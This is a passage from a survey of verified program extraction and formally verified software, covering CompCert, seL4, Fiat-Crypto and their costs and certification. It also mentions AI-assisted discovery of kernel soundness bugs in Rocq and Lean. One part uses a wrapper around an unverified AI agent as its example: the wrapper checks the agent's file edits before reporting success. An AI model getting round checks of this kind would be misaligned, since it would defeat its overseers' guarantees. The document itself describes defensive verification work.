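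The theorems also don't cover some other parts of the tool or the code that users write in place of axioms. In April 2025 the project's documentation still marked function inlining, the treatment of infinite data structures and the interface file generator as unverified. The Rocq package index (2026) dates version 1.0.0, for Rocq 9.1, to 13 March 2026. The developers build the tool by extracting it with the old, unverified extraction and then using the result to extract it again, so the build still depends on unverified code.

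Andrici and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for F\*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. Unverified code may break the assumptions of the verified code it is linked with, by accident or because an attacker controls it. Their tool, SEIO\*, extracts F\* programs that read and write files. They prove that it satisfies robust relational hyperproperty preservation, which means roughly that anything linked code can do to the extracted program, some F\* code could already have done to the original. So a property that holds in F\* no matter what code the program is linked with still holds after extraction.

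SEIO\*'s running example is a wrapper for an unverified AI agent. The wrapper reads a file, lets the agent edit it, reads it again, and reports success only if a checking function accepts the change. By the theorem, this guarantee also holds for the extracted wrapper whatever the agent does, provided the agent is a program in SEIO\*'s target language, a small typed language in which every program terminates.

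SEIO\* also reduces how much of quotation must be trusted. A helper program builds a typing derivation, which records step by step how the parts of the function fit together. F\* then checks that the derivation belongs to that function, and the check fails if the helper has made a mistake. A second program, which Andrici and colleagues proved correct once for all derivations, generates code from the derivation. So far SEIO\* handles only a small part of F\*, without general recursion, and its theorem covers the translation only as far as the target language, which other tools then compile. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote about 80 of the project's roughly 900 definitions, mostly proofs of lemmas that the researchers had stated.

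### Compilers with proofs

One way to remove the OCaml compiler from the trusted base is to generate code for a verified compiler. CertiCoq translates Coq programs into C, which CompCert, a verified C compiler, can turn into machine code. Œuf, by Mullen and colleagues, compiles a restricted part of Coq's language to assembly code. For each program, it checks that the syntax tree computes back to the original function, so the quotation step that produces the tree does not have to be trusted.

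CakeML, a dialect of the programming language ML, has a verified compiler. The proof assistant HOL4, whose logic is simpler than Rocq's, generates CakeML code along with a proof that the code is correct. *Peregrine* (2026) gives this as an example of a path that is formally verified from end to end.

Building such a path for every pair of proof assistant and target language would repeat much of the work, so the Peregrine project shares the middle part. Programs from Rocq, Agda or Lean are all translated into an intermediate language, λ□, from which Peregrine can generate OCaml, C, Rust, CakeML, Elm or WebAssembly. According to the project, the shared part and the generators for OCaml and WebAssembly have been proved correct. Theorems covering the whole translation from source program to final code remain a long-term goal. The developers have used Peregrine to extract programs from an Agda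 specification of a blockchain protocol.

Some users need kinds of code that these tools do not produce. *Crane Lowers Rocq Safely into C++* (2026) reports that Bloomberg, the financial data company, found no suitable extractor and is developing one that generates C++ in the company's own style. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) presents a pipeline for firmware on microcontrollers, the small chips inside sensors and actuators.

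Arends compares the running times of several benchmark programs. The table shows four of them, with the standard extraction, compiled by OCaml's native compiler at the better of two settings, as 1:

| Program | Standard extraction | Verified extraction | CertiCoq |
|---|---|---|---|
| vs_easy | 1 | 1.10 | 2.59 |
| vs_hard | 1 | 1.39 | 1.85 |
| binom | 1 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| sha_fast | 1 | 1.08 | 1.43 |

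On three of the four, the verified pipeline reduces speed by a tenth or less, a small loss in exchange for removing the extraction code from the trusted base. The CertiCoq figures come from code compiled with gcc, an unverified C compiler, so they do not measure the slowdown from using CompCert.

Dima measured a larger gap by sending Lean programs through Rocq's pipeline. On average they ran about 2.5 times slower than with Lean's own compiler, which has not been proved correct. Much of the difference comes from arrays. A Lean program cannot change an array, so each update yields a new one. Lean's runtime counts the references to each array and overwrites the old one in place if nothing else refers to it. OCaml's runtime keeps no such count, so safe ways to update an array are slower there. Lean also gains speed by replacing some definitions with handwritten C, which may not behave the same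 way.

### Extraction as proof search

Converting a string to uppercase shows why extracted code is often slow. Pit-Claudel (2021), in *Relational compilation for end-to-end verification*, writes this task in Coq as `String.map Char.toupper str`. A Coq string is a linked list of characters, so the extracted OCaml program follows a pointer to each character in turn and builds a second list for the result. On a long string it may also overflow the stack. A C programmer would overwrite the characters where they are:

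```
for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
  str[i] = toupper(str[i]);
```

The loop is correct only if nothing uses the original string afterwards. A general-purpose compiler would have to establish this for every program it compiles, which most compilers do not attempt.

Pit-Claudel's alternative, relational compilation, compiles a Coq program s by proving that there is a low-level program p that computes the same result. The proof starts with p blank. Each lemma matches a pattern in s with a fragment of low-level code, and applying it fills in part of p and leaves smaller goals to prove. The lemma for addition is that if one fragment computes x and another computes y, then their sum computes x + y. The lemma for `map` is that an in-place loop is correct if its body handles one character correctly and nothing uses the old string again. Finishing the proof completes p, so this method applies the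 idea of program extraction to compilation itself.

Pit-Claudel's tool for this, Rupicola, runs inside Coq and automates the search. It generates code in Bedrock2, a low-level language from MIT, and that code needs no garbage collector. Users can add lemmas for their own optimisations, including some that apply to a single program. Since every addition needs a proof, a poorly chosen one cannot make the output wrong, though it can leave the search stuck. However, Rupicola translates only patterns for which someone has supplied a lemma. Pit-Claudel recommends it for small programs where speed matters, the kind that experts write directly in C. In his benchmarks, the generated code performed comparably to handwritten C. Outside contributors have used Rupicola for the Montgomery ladder, a central routine in elliptic-curve cryptography.

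This suits a runtime monitor, which has to be fast and may run on a chip with little memory. But a person still has to write the function that Rupicola compiles and choose its algorithm.

### Running a proof that nobody wrote to be run

Nobody chose the algorithm in the Nijmegen constructive proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra with running time in mind. On paper, it is about as efficient as the Newton–Raphson method, a standard way of finding roots.

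Cruz-Filipe and Spitters report in *Program extraction from large proof developments* that their first attempt exhausted the computer's resources before producing a program. The formalisation treated every statement as data, so extraction kept every proof. They then separated the statements with computational content from those without, which allowed extraction to delete over 90% of the proof terms. The resulting program was still 15 megabytes.

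A small change in one definition then nearly halved the program, to about 8 megabytes. A real number is defined by a sequence of fractions whose terms must, from some point on, differ by less than any chosen positive ε. For real numbers, a constructive proof of x < y contains data, namely a positive gap between the two and the point in their sequences from which the gap persists. A proof of x ≤ y only denies that y < x, so it contains no data. Replacing "less than ε" with "at most ε" in the definition leaves the mathematics unchanged but lets extraction delete more. The part of the program that defines the real numbers shrank by 80%.

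Cruz-Filipe and Letouzey (2005), in *A Large-Scale Experiment in Executing Extracted Programs*, were the first to compile and run the root-finding program. When they gave it x² − 2, whose roots are ±√2, it had not finished after a week.

The program was too large to analyse, so they studied two smaller ones from the same library. One computes the number e by adding up 1/n! for n = 0, 1, 2, …. At first it produced five approximations immediately and a sixth after a few seconds, but it had not produced the seventh after more than an hour. It was computing each factorial by counting up from zero one at a time, then converting the result to a real number as 1 + 1 + … + 1. To divide by a real number, the program also needs a proof that the number is not zero, because that proof shows how far from zero it is. The proof that n! is not zero computed the factorial again.

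Cruz-Filipe and Letouzey rewrote the definitions and proofs in several rounds. The largest gain came from bypassing the library's abstract interface to the real numbers. The interface offered only 0, 1 and the basic operations, so that proofs would hold for any construction of the reals, and the program had to build every fraction from those. They then compared the improved program with the same algorithm in Mathematica, a commercial mathematics system:

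| Approximation of e | Extracted OCaml program | Mathematica |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | 0.11 s | 0.00007 s |
| 60th | 8.99 s | 0.0013 s |
| 100th | 68.77 s | 0.0058 s |
| 140th | 285.66 s | 0.0166 s |

At the 100th approximation, the extracted program took about 12,000 times as long as Mathematica, even though Mathematica ran on a machine about a third as fast. Cruz-Filipe and Letouzey still found the result encouraging because the ratio grew only in proportion to the number of steps.

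The other program computes √2, which the root-finder does constantly. It took more than 52 hours to produce its first non-trivial approximation. The usual method, bisection, starts with an interval that contains the root, tests the sign of the function at the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the sign changes. This fails constructively because no program can determine the sign of an arbitrary real number that may be zero. The library's proof therefore looks for a nearby point where the function is certainly not zero. Its search method works for a very general class of functions, and for polynomials this meant rewriting the whole polynomial in an elaborate form at every step.

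But x² − 2 is increasing on the relevant interval, which makes the search unnecessary. The function has different values at the two points that divide the interval into thirds, so at most one of those values is zero. The program computes both with increasing precision until one is clearly positive or negative. A program extracted from a proof along these lines found the second approximation in 16 seconds, and some rewriting reduced that to about 5, though each further approximation took roughly three times as long as the one before.

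General lemmas and abstract interfaces make proofs shorter and easier to reuse, but they slow down extracted programs. A program extracted from a general lemma has to compute facts that a more specialised lemma would assume, and an abstract interface hides shortcuts the program could use. Cruz-Filipe and Letouzey concluded that there was little hope of ever getting a practical program from this library. Letouzey and Schwichtenberg had meanwhile formalised the theorem again, this time with extraction in mind.

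Konečný, Park and Thies (2022), in *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory*, avoid much of this time by leaving the arithmetic to existing software. They state the basic operations on real numbers and their properties as axioms in Coq, instead of constructing the real numbers there. Extraction then replaces each operation with the corresponding one in AERN, a Haskell library for exact real arithmetic that can compute results to any desired precision. Their examples include finding roots of functions and computing square roots of real and complex numbers. The extracted programs had only a small overhead over programs written by hand for AERN and used similar amounts of memory, so the 52 hours were not inherent to extracting programs about real numbers.

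In exchange, more has to be trusted. The proofs assume that AERN's operations are correct, and a separate argument that the axioms are sound has been made on paper but not in Coq. AERN is also a lenient speed baseline for control software, because exact real arithmetic is slower than the floating-point arithmetic built into processors.

Even here, a plain test of x < y never stops if the two numbers are equal. A program can avoid this by testing x < y + δ and y < x + δ in parallel, where δ is a small tolerance. At least one of these is always true, so the program stops when it confirms either one. If x and y differ by less than δ, both are true and it may give either answer. A monitor that checks a vehicle's speed this way could therefore accept a speed slightly above the threshold, so its designer must set the threshold at least δ below the highest safe speed.

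## Finished systems: what was proved, where they run and what they cost

The Nijmegen root-finder never became practical, but other proved programs now run in power stations, browsers, trains and cars. Their developers intended to run the programs and chose the algorithms accordingly.

### CompCert and the code it compiles

Leroy and colleagues at Inria, the French computer science institute, developed CompCert, a C compiler extracted from Coq functions. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) state its theorem in *CompCert* for a source program S and a compiled program C. If the compiler reports no error, every observable behaviour of C is either one that S allows or an improvement on one, in which C behaves in a defined way where S did not. A program's observable behaviour is its sequence of inputs and outputs, and whether it ends, crashes or runs forever.

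The clause about improvement gives no guarantee once a C program does something the C standard leaves undefined, such as writing to a third element of a two-element array. The compiled program might overwrite a return address and jump to arbitrary code, or CompCert might remove the write because nothing reads the array. The theorem allows both, so it only helps users who have ruled out such errors in their source code by other means. It also doesn't rule out mistakes in what the source program computes, so a wrong formula in a controller will also be wrong in the machine code.

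CompCert compiles in 20 passes through 11 intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof, which matches the steps of the program before the pass with steps of the program after it, and the main theorem combines these proofs. The register allocator decides which values stay in the processor's fastest memory. Since version 2.0, according to the CompCert project's website, the compiler has checked each allocation after computing it. Only the checker needs a proof, so the allocator can use any heuristic. The preprocessor, assembler and linker come from other suppliers and have no proof.

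The original development had about 35,000 lines of Coq. Ringer and colleagues report that the compiler itself made up 13% of those lines, and specifications and proofs made up the rest. By 2018 the development had grown to 100,000 lines and taken 6 person-years of work.

MTU Friedrichshafen uses CompCert to compile software for diesel engines that drive emergency generators in nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, each engine can supply up to 7 megawatts to the systems that control and cool the reactor. The software combines handwritten C with C generated from models in SCADE, an industrial language for control software. MTU used to compile it with optimisations switched off, because optimising made compiler errors more likely and the machine code harder to trace back to the source. But new compiler bugs kept appearing, and engineers had to assess each one and sometimes change their code.

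MTU had previously avoided compiler optimisations, but CompCert's proof let it use them. The computed upper bound on processor load fell by about 28%, and the bound on stack memory by about 40%. These reductions are relative to unoptimised code, so they don't show that CompCert optimises better than other compilers. Changing compilers required one edit to the C source and some handwritten assembly code for interrupts.

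CompCert's theorem starts from C, but MTU's engineers design the controller in SCADE and rely on a code generator that has been validated but not proved correct. Vélus, a research compiler written and proved in Coq like CompCert, extends the proof to Lustre, the research language from which SCADE descends. *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2025) lists it among the projects built on CompCert. A Lustre program is a set of equations between streams of values. For example, `n = 0 fby (n + 1)`, where `fby` means "followed by", defines the stream 0, 1, 2 and so on, with one value per controller cycle. Vélus translates such equations into one of CompCert's C-like languages. Its theorem states that if the equations determine the outputs for given inputs, the resulting assembly code reads those inputs and writes those outputs, cycle after cycle. The equations are the specification, so an engineer still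 has to check that they describe the right controller. Industry continues to use SCADE's own generator.

### Cryptography in browsers and kernels

Cryptographic arithmetic is unusually well suited to proof because its specification is short. The widely used elliptic curve Curve25519 uses arithmetic modulo the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The specification of addition is that add(x, y) = (x + y) mod p for all x and y.

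The code is much harder to write. A processor handles 64 bits at a time, so a program has to split each number into several parts, and the best split depends on the prime and the processor. Fast code also relies on shortcuts. Since 2²⁵⁵ and 19 leave the same remainder when divided by p, the program can replace a·2²⁵⁵ + b with 19a + b. The same shortcut works for the small prime 29, which is 2⁵ − 3. For example, 100 is 3·2⁵ + 4, so it becomes 3·3 + 4 = 13, which is the remainder when 100 is divided by 29. Experts used to write and check such code by hand for each prime.

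Fiat-Crypto, presented in *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen et al., 2019), replaces that work with a library of general algorithms in Coq. A user supplies the prime and a few other parameters, and a compiler specialises the algorithms to them. The proof covers every step from the one-line specification to low-level C. The output uses only a restricted set of instructions, which prevents an attacker from learning a secret key by timing the program. The trusted base consists of Coq's proof checker, a simple program that prints the C text, and the C compiler and related tools. Unlike code extracted to OCaml, the final program has no garbage collector.

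Google put the generated code for the curves Curve25519 and P-256 into BoringSSL, its cryptographic library, which Chrome, Android and the network company Cloudflare use. *Fiat Cryptography*, a set of slides by the developers, estimates that the generated code runs in probably more than 95% of browsers' HTTPS connections. It is therefore one of the most widely used products of a proof assistant, though it does only a small part of the work in each connection.

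It is not always obvious which code a proof covers. BoringSSL also has a handwritten C routine for the extended greatest common divisor, which cryptographic software uses to compute inverses. Fiat-Crypto has a port of that algorithm that has been proved correct. But *GCD* (2026) points out that nothing formally links the port to the C routine, so a later change to the C code could introduce an error without affecting the proof.

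Later work has made the generated code faster. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes a project that passes Fiat-Crypto's output for P-256 to a superoptimiser, which searches for faster instruction sequences. A verified checker then confirms that the new code is equivalent to the old. As with CompCert's register allocator, the search can use any method, because the checker rejects wrong results.

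HACL\* is a broader cryptographic library, written and verified in F\* and extracted to C. Its developers proved that each routine computes what its specification requires, accesses memory safely, and does not branch on secrets in ways that an attacker could time. The generated C also had to satisfy the maintainers of Firefox and Linux. According to *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021), such projects adopt only C that looks like ordinary C, without the tables of function pointers that general-purpose code usually needs. The developers therefore prove a general algorithm once and have the tools specialise it before generating C. This avoids the kind of abstract interface that slowed the Nijmegen programs.

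### Aircraft separation and driverless trains

The pilot of a drone on the ground cannot look out of a window for other aircraft. NASA's DAIDALUS software warns such pilots when another aircraft is getting too close and shows which headings, speeds and altitudes would keep them apart. "Too close" has an exact definition in DO-365, the US standard for these systems. Under its 2017 definition for en-route flight, two aircraft are too close if three conditions hold:

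- Their altitudes differ by at most 450 feet.
- If they continue as they are, they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- A modified time to closest approach, (r² − 4000²)/(r·c), is at most 35 seconds, where r is their horizontal distance in feet and c is their closing speed in feet per second.

Two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude and closing at 500 feet per second would meet this definition when they are about 18,400 feet apart.

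Researchers at NASA Langley used the proof assistant PVS to prove that their algorithm predicts a violation within its look-ahead period if and only if one will occur. The theorem assumes that both aircraft keep a constant velocity and that their measured positions are correct. Programmers wrote the software in Java and C++ instead of extracting it from the proof, then compared its results with those of the PVS model on many test cases. The proof therefore covers the algorithm but not the running code. DO-365 includes the software, called DAIDALUS, as a reference implementation.

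Railway engineers have linked proof and code more closely with the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial developed. An engineer starts with an abstract model made up of variables, operations that change them, and an invariant that must always hold, for example that no section of track contains two trains. The engineer then refines the model in stages. An operation that first reads "choose any free route" might become a loop that searches a table. At every stage, a tool generates the statements that must be proved to show that each operation preserves the invariant and that the new version does only what the previous one allowed. The last stage uses only constructs found in ordinary programming languages, and a translator turns it into Ada or C. The phrase "correct by construction" therefore fits the B method well, although the translator must be trusted.

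The best-known example is line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since October 1998. Matra Transport, now part of Siemens, wrote the line's safety-critical software in B. Abrial later gave the size as 115,000 lines of B, which the translator turned into 86,000 lines of Ada. The tools generated 27,800 statements to prove. Automatic provers handled about 92% of them, and people spent 7.1 person-months proving the rest. Matra dropped unit tests for this code. The computers attach a check code to each value to protect against faults in the compiler and hardware, and they stop the train if a code doesn't match.

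### seL4, which people wrote first and proved afterwards

The seL4 microkernel is the main example of after-the-fact verification. A microkernel is the small part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, gives the kernel's size in 2009 as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly and the code that starts the kernel.

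*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes how the kernel's developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and then translated it into C by hand in about two person-months. The correctness proof, in Isabelle, shows that the prototype's design follows an abstract specification and that the C code follows the design, so the C code never does anything the specification forbids. Later proofs show that the kernel also enforces integrity and confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot change or learn data without authorisation. Another tool checks that the compiled machine code matches the C, so the C compiler does not have to be trusted.

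The group could in principle have generated the kernel from the working functional program it already had. But such a program needs a language runtime, and Klein and colleagues note that runtimes tend to be much larger than all of seL4. Handwritten C also made the kernel fast. The verified version sends a message between programs in 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the group's best unverified version and 206 for OKL4, a related commercial kernel with hand-tuned assembly code.

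The seL4 proof from specification to design took 8 person-years, and the proof from design to C took 3. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) gives their sizes as 120,000 and 50,000 lines. Generating the C code automatically would therefore have saved at most about a quarter of the 11 person-years specific to seL4. Most of the effort went into showing that the design was right, particularly finding invariants and proving that every operation preserves them, and extraction would not have avoided this work.

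A proof of functional correctness does not cover timing, which a real-time system must also guarantee. In their first analysis, the group found that an interrupt might wait about a second. After they redesigned parts of the kernel, the safe upper bound was 481 microseconds, and the longest delay they measured was 95 microseconds. Some of the redesigned parts had not yet been verified in 2014.

*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that the kernel now protects autonomous aircraft, national security systems and mass-produced electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO. In 2021, DARPA, the US defence research agency, invited participants at a hacking conference to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. seL4 provides no file system, network support or device drivers, and most successful deployments have needed help from its creators or several graduates of their university. The proofs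 cover only a single processor core and assume that the hardware works correctly.

### What the proofs cost

The table compares the systems that have the most detailed figures with L4 Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof, and with the industry's rule of thumb for certification at level EAL6 of the Common Criteria. The Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products, and its highest level is EAL7. A dash marks a missing figure.

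| System | Person-years | Proof per line of code | Cost per line of code | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6 | about 7 lines (original version) | – | – |
| Métro line 14 | 0.6 (manual proof only) | 1.3 lines of B, including the model | – | – |
| seL4 | 22.7 (2.2 code, 20.5 proof) | 23 lines | $362 | 1 person-year for a change to under 5% of the code |
| seL4, if repeated for a new kernel | 8 (estimate) | – | $127 | – |
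| L4 Pistachio, no proof | 6 | none | $100 | – |
| EAL6 rule of thumb | – | – | $1,000 | – |

The ratios of proof to code are not directly comparable, because a line of functional code often does more than a line of C, and a compiler is a different kind of program from a kernel. The amount of proof written per person-year was closer, averaging about 17,000 lines of Coq across CompCert's 6 person-years and about 18,000 lines of Isabelle across the 11 person-years spent specifically on seL4. The remaining roughly 9 person-years of seL4's proof effort went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, which is the main reason the estimate for a new kernel is lower.

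Line 14 needed far less manual proof than seL4, even though its code is about ten times as long. The final stage of B allows no pointers or run-time memory allocation, so automatic provers can prove most of the statements. The 7.1 person-months of manual proof also exclude the work of writing the models and arranging them so that the provers would succeed.

The comparison with conventional development favours proof, but almost all the figures come from seL4's own developers. They put the cost of seL4 at about a third of the EAL6 rule of thumb, for stronger assurance. The $362 per line covers design, code and the correctness proof, but not evaluation by an outside laboratory. It also leaves out the security proofs, the check of the machine code and some later work, which together took another 8.5 person-years. Including these at the same rate per person-year would raise the cost to about $500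 per line. seL4 still cost two to three times as much as low-assurance code, according to an estimate in a blog post from the seL4 group, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016).

The developers of the Standard Mail Guard, a US government system for controlling email between networks, kept detailed records of their time from 1987 to 1992. Formal specification and the other formal work required for the highest security rating of the time added about 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software. That was much less than the proof added for seL4, but the work did not include a machine-checked proof of the code.

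Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, estimates that verifying seL4 took half a person-day per line of C, and argues that bugs in most software cost less than proving their absence would. By that reasoning, proof makes sense only for code whose failure is very expensive or which many systems share. Heiser likewise thinks the effort for seL4 is justifiable only because so many systems can reuse the kernel.

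Small programs may take much less effort to prove. Heiser states that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, because each new operation has to preserve the invariants of all the others. If that held for small programs, a runtime monitor with a specification a tenth the size of seL4's would take a hundredth of the effort, or about six weeks instead of eleven years. No system in the table tests this extrapolation, and proving a monitor would still require someone with the right training.

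### Keeping a proof up to date

Changing proved code means repairing the proof as well. Klein and colleagues found that the cost depended less on the size of a change than on how many invariants it affected:

- Small optimisations that took a day to program took two or three days to verify.
- A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and program, and about a week of proof work.
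- Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
- A new kind of access right, which the kernel creates and deletes during communication, changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify. It broke assumptions on which proofs throughout the kernel relied.

The developers therefore try out new features in an unverified version and verify only those worth the effort. Users who want the proof have to wait for it. A version of seL4 for mixed-criticality systems, in which critical and less critical programs share a processor, was available for years before its proof. The seL4 16.0.0 release notes (2026) report that the correctness proof for this version is complete on 64-bit RISC-V processors and still in progress on 64-bit Arm. seL4's proofs now exceed a million lines, five times as many as in 2009.

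A guarantee can also lapse when the kernel itself has not changed. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that seL4's timing analysis became unusable around 2017 because nobody was maintaining the tool it relied on and reliable execution times for the processor's instructions were no longer available. Researchers restored the analysis in 2026 for a different type of processor. CompCert's developers have a milder version of this problem because they have to keep adapting their proofs to new versions of Rocq.

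### What certification gives for a proof

Authorities certify an aircraft, a train or a nuclear plant's control system as a whole, and software standards set out the evidence they expect. The main software standard for civil aircraft, DO-178C, sets objectives that become stricter with the consequences of a failure, up to level A for software whose failure could cause a crash. Developers usually meet many of these objectives by testing. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* explains that the supplement DO-333 allows formal methods to complement or replace some tests. DO-333 covers theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which computes a safe overestimate of everything a program can do.

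A separate standard, DO-330, governs software tools. According to AdaCore, which sells tools for such projects, developers can rely on a tool's output without checking it only if the tool is qualified for that particular project. A general theorem about a compiler therefore does not by itself let developers skip checking the compiler's output.

CompCert took a long time to meet these requirements. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues evaluated it for level A flight-control software at Airbus in 2011 and discussed the certification issues. Its first qualification to earn credit under DO-178C came about fifteen years later, in early 2026, for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. This took "a huge effort", according to the project's website. According to *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), by AbsInt, which sells CompCert,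 the credit lets developers use the proof to show that properties of the source code also hold for the machine code, even with optimisation. If they have formally verified a property of the source, they can then omit certain tests of the machine code.

MTU's earlier qualification of CompCert, under the nuclear software standard IEC 60880, shows what a theorem leaves for other evidence to cover. MTU requires every critical tool to have a structured development process, a good record with users, and validation. The proof covered most of the compilation itself, but the remaining steps each needed something else:

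- For the preprocessor, MTU ran a test suite and used another tool to check that its source code contained only features the suite covered.
- The static analyser Astrée looked for undefined behaviour in the source code, to which CompCert's theorem does not apply.
- A tool called Valex compared the finished executable, instruction by instruction, with the assembly code that CompCert had generated.

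Astrée and Valex then needed qualification too. MTU's coding rules made all this easier by restricting engineers to a small, well-understood part of C.

Railway standards have accepted proof for longer. EN 50128, the European railway software standard until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023, highly recommended formal methods for the two highest safety levels. The line 14 project replaced unit tests with proof but kept integration tests and track trials.

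Certification schemes can also give little reward for the strongest proofs. Even EAL7 does not require a formal link between a product's design and its code, so a company that wants only the certificate has no reason to pay for one. This link is the main distinction of seL4's proof. Klein and colleagues contrast seL4 with INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial kernel that passed an evaluation at EAL6+. The proof for INTEGRITY-178B covers a detailed handwritten model, and only an informal argument connects that model to the code.

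### Projects that stopped early

These effort figures come from projects that succeeded. Researchers seldom publish a full account of a proof they gave up, so a typical attempt, counting failures, probably takes more effort. Klein and colleagues mention several attempts at operating systems that fell short. In the late 1970s, the UCLA Secure Unix project spent 5 person-years and finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs about the code. To make the proofs easier, it had also simplified the kernel so much that the kernel ran about ten times slower. A later German project, Verisoft-XT, set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine. It abandoned that proof and demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised version instead.

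The successful teams were also unusual in that many of their members had helped create the tools they used. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

These teams also chose tasks that people could specify. C has a written standard, modular arithmetic has a one-line definition, and regulators had defined "too close" with three inequalities. seL4's designers wrote their own specification and could change the kernel when a proof became too difficult. The costs per line therefore do not apply to a task without a specification, such as recognising a pedestrian.

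## Faults found in verified software and in proof checkers

Researchers have searched proved software for faults to find out which layers of the trusted base fail in practice. At first they used random test programs and code review. In 2026, people also began using language models to try to make proof checkers accept false theorems.

### Random tests of C compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number that summarises the final values of its variables. Yang and colleagues compiled every program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. The method needs programs with only one correct result, so Csmith avoids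 all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard of the time.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which more than 325 bugs were reported to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was one of the 11. Six of its bugs were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. One of them affected this function:

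```
int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

One faulty case was a C function that checks whether −1 is smaller than `1 && x`. The function should always return 1, because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1. Code compiled by CompCert 1.6 returned 0 because it compared the values as unsigned numbers, which converts −1 to the largest 32-bit number. After reports of such faults, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover these conversions.

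Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler tried to reserve 44,432 bytes of stack with an instruction whose 16-bit field is too small for that number. The model left out this limit, so the proof succeeded anyway, but the assembler caught the error.

Yang and colleagues also found bugs in the middle end (the passes that optimise the program) of every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose middle end had been proved correct. After about six CPU-years of testing, the early 2011 development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs.

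This is strong evidence for the proved passes, but only on the kinds of program that Csmith writes, which contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers. The result is therefore little evidence that the passes correctly handle, for example, an engine controller's floating-point arithmetic. A random tester can also stop finding bugs in a compiler that still has them. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that Csmith had apparently reached this stage with GCC and LLVM when other methods found many more bugs.

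### Three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Two, Verdi and Chapar, were written and proved in Coq and extracted to OCaml. The third, IronFleet, was verified in Dafny. The researchers reviewed the code and tested it by simulating duplicated and reordered network packets, half-finished disk writes and failing system calls. They also checked whether each bug found in one system occurred in the others.

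"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. The researchers found none in the protocols that keep copies of the data consistent, although they spent more than eight months searching and looked for protocol bugs in particular. They did find many protocol bugs in the bug records of mature systems without proofs.

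The shim layer's bugs were mostly ordinary programming mistakes:

- Verdi's server assumed that a single read from the network would return a complete request. A partial request crashed it.
- Verdi erased its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data.
- Chapar applied an update again if the network delivered it twice, so an old value could overwrite a newer one.

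One of the eleven faults occurred while extracted code was running. When a Verdi server falls behind, another server runs a function extracted from Coq to list the log entries the first has missed. The function calls itself once per entry, so more than 500,000 missing entries exhausted the stack and crashed the server running it. The lagging server could then crash the others one by one. The proof was still valid because it did not cover memory use.

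Two of the faults in IronFleet's verification tools could make the tools report success for an incorrect program. One occurred when the operating system interrupted the verifier at the wrong moment.

IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems and no shim-layer bugs. This suggests that developers can remove many such faults by extending the proof to the interface, though three research prototypes are a small sample. Fonseca and colleagues also built tests for the unproved parts, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

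In a mailing-list discussion of the study, Jones (2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*) objected to the comparison with unproved systems. Jones argued that the fair question is which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The study can't answer that because it compared bugs, not effort.

### False theorems that a kernel accepted

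Neither study looked for faults in the kernel of a proof assistant. Such a fault can be far more damaging than a crash because it may let someone prove a falsehood. In these logics every statement follows from a contradiction, so that person could then "prove" that any program meets any specification.

In 2026 a researcher guiding Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) acknowledges that people have also found such faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

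Lean's releases between 22 July and 21 August 2026 fixed eight confirmed faults of this kind, seven in the kernel and one in the runtime system beneath it. People found all eight with the help of AI. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the fault fixed in that release.

The next fault became the best known. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and otherwise tripling it and adding one, always leads to 1. According to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), Lean reported that the disproof depended on no axioms. The disproof also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

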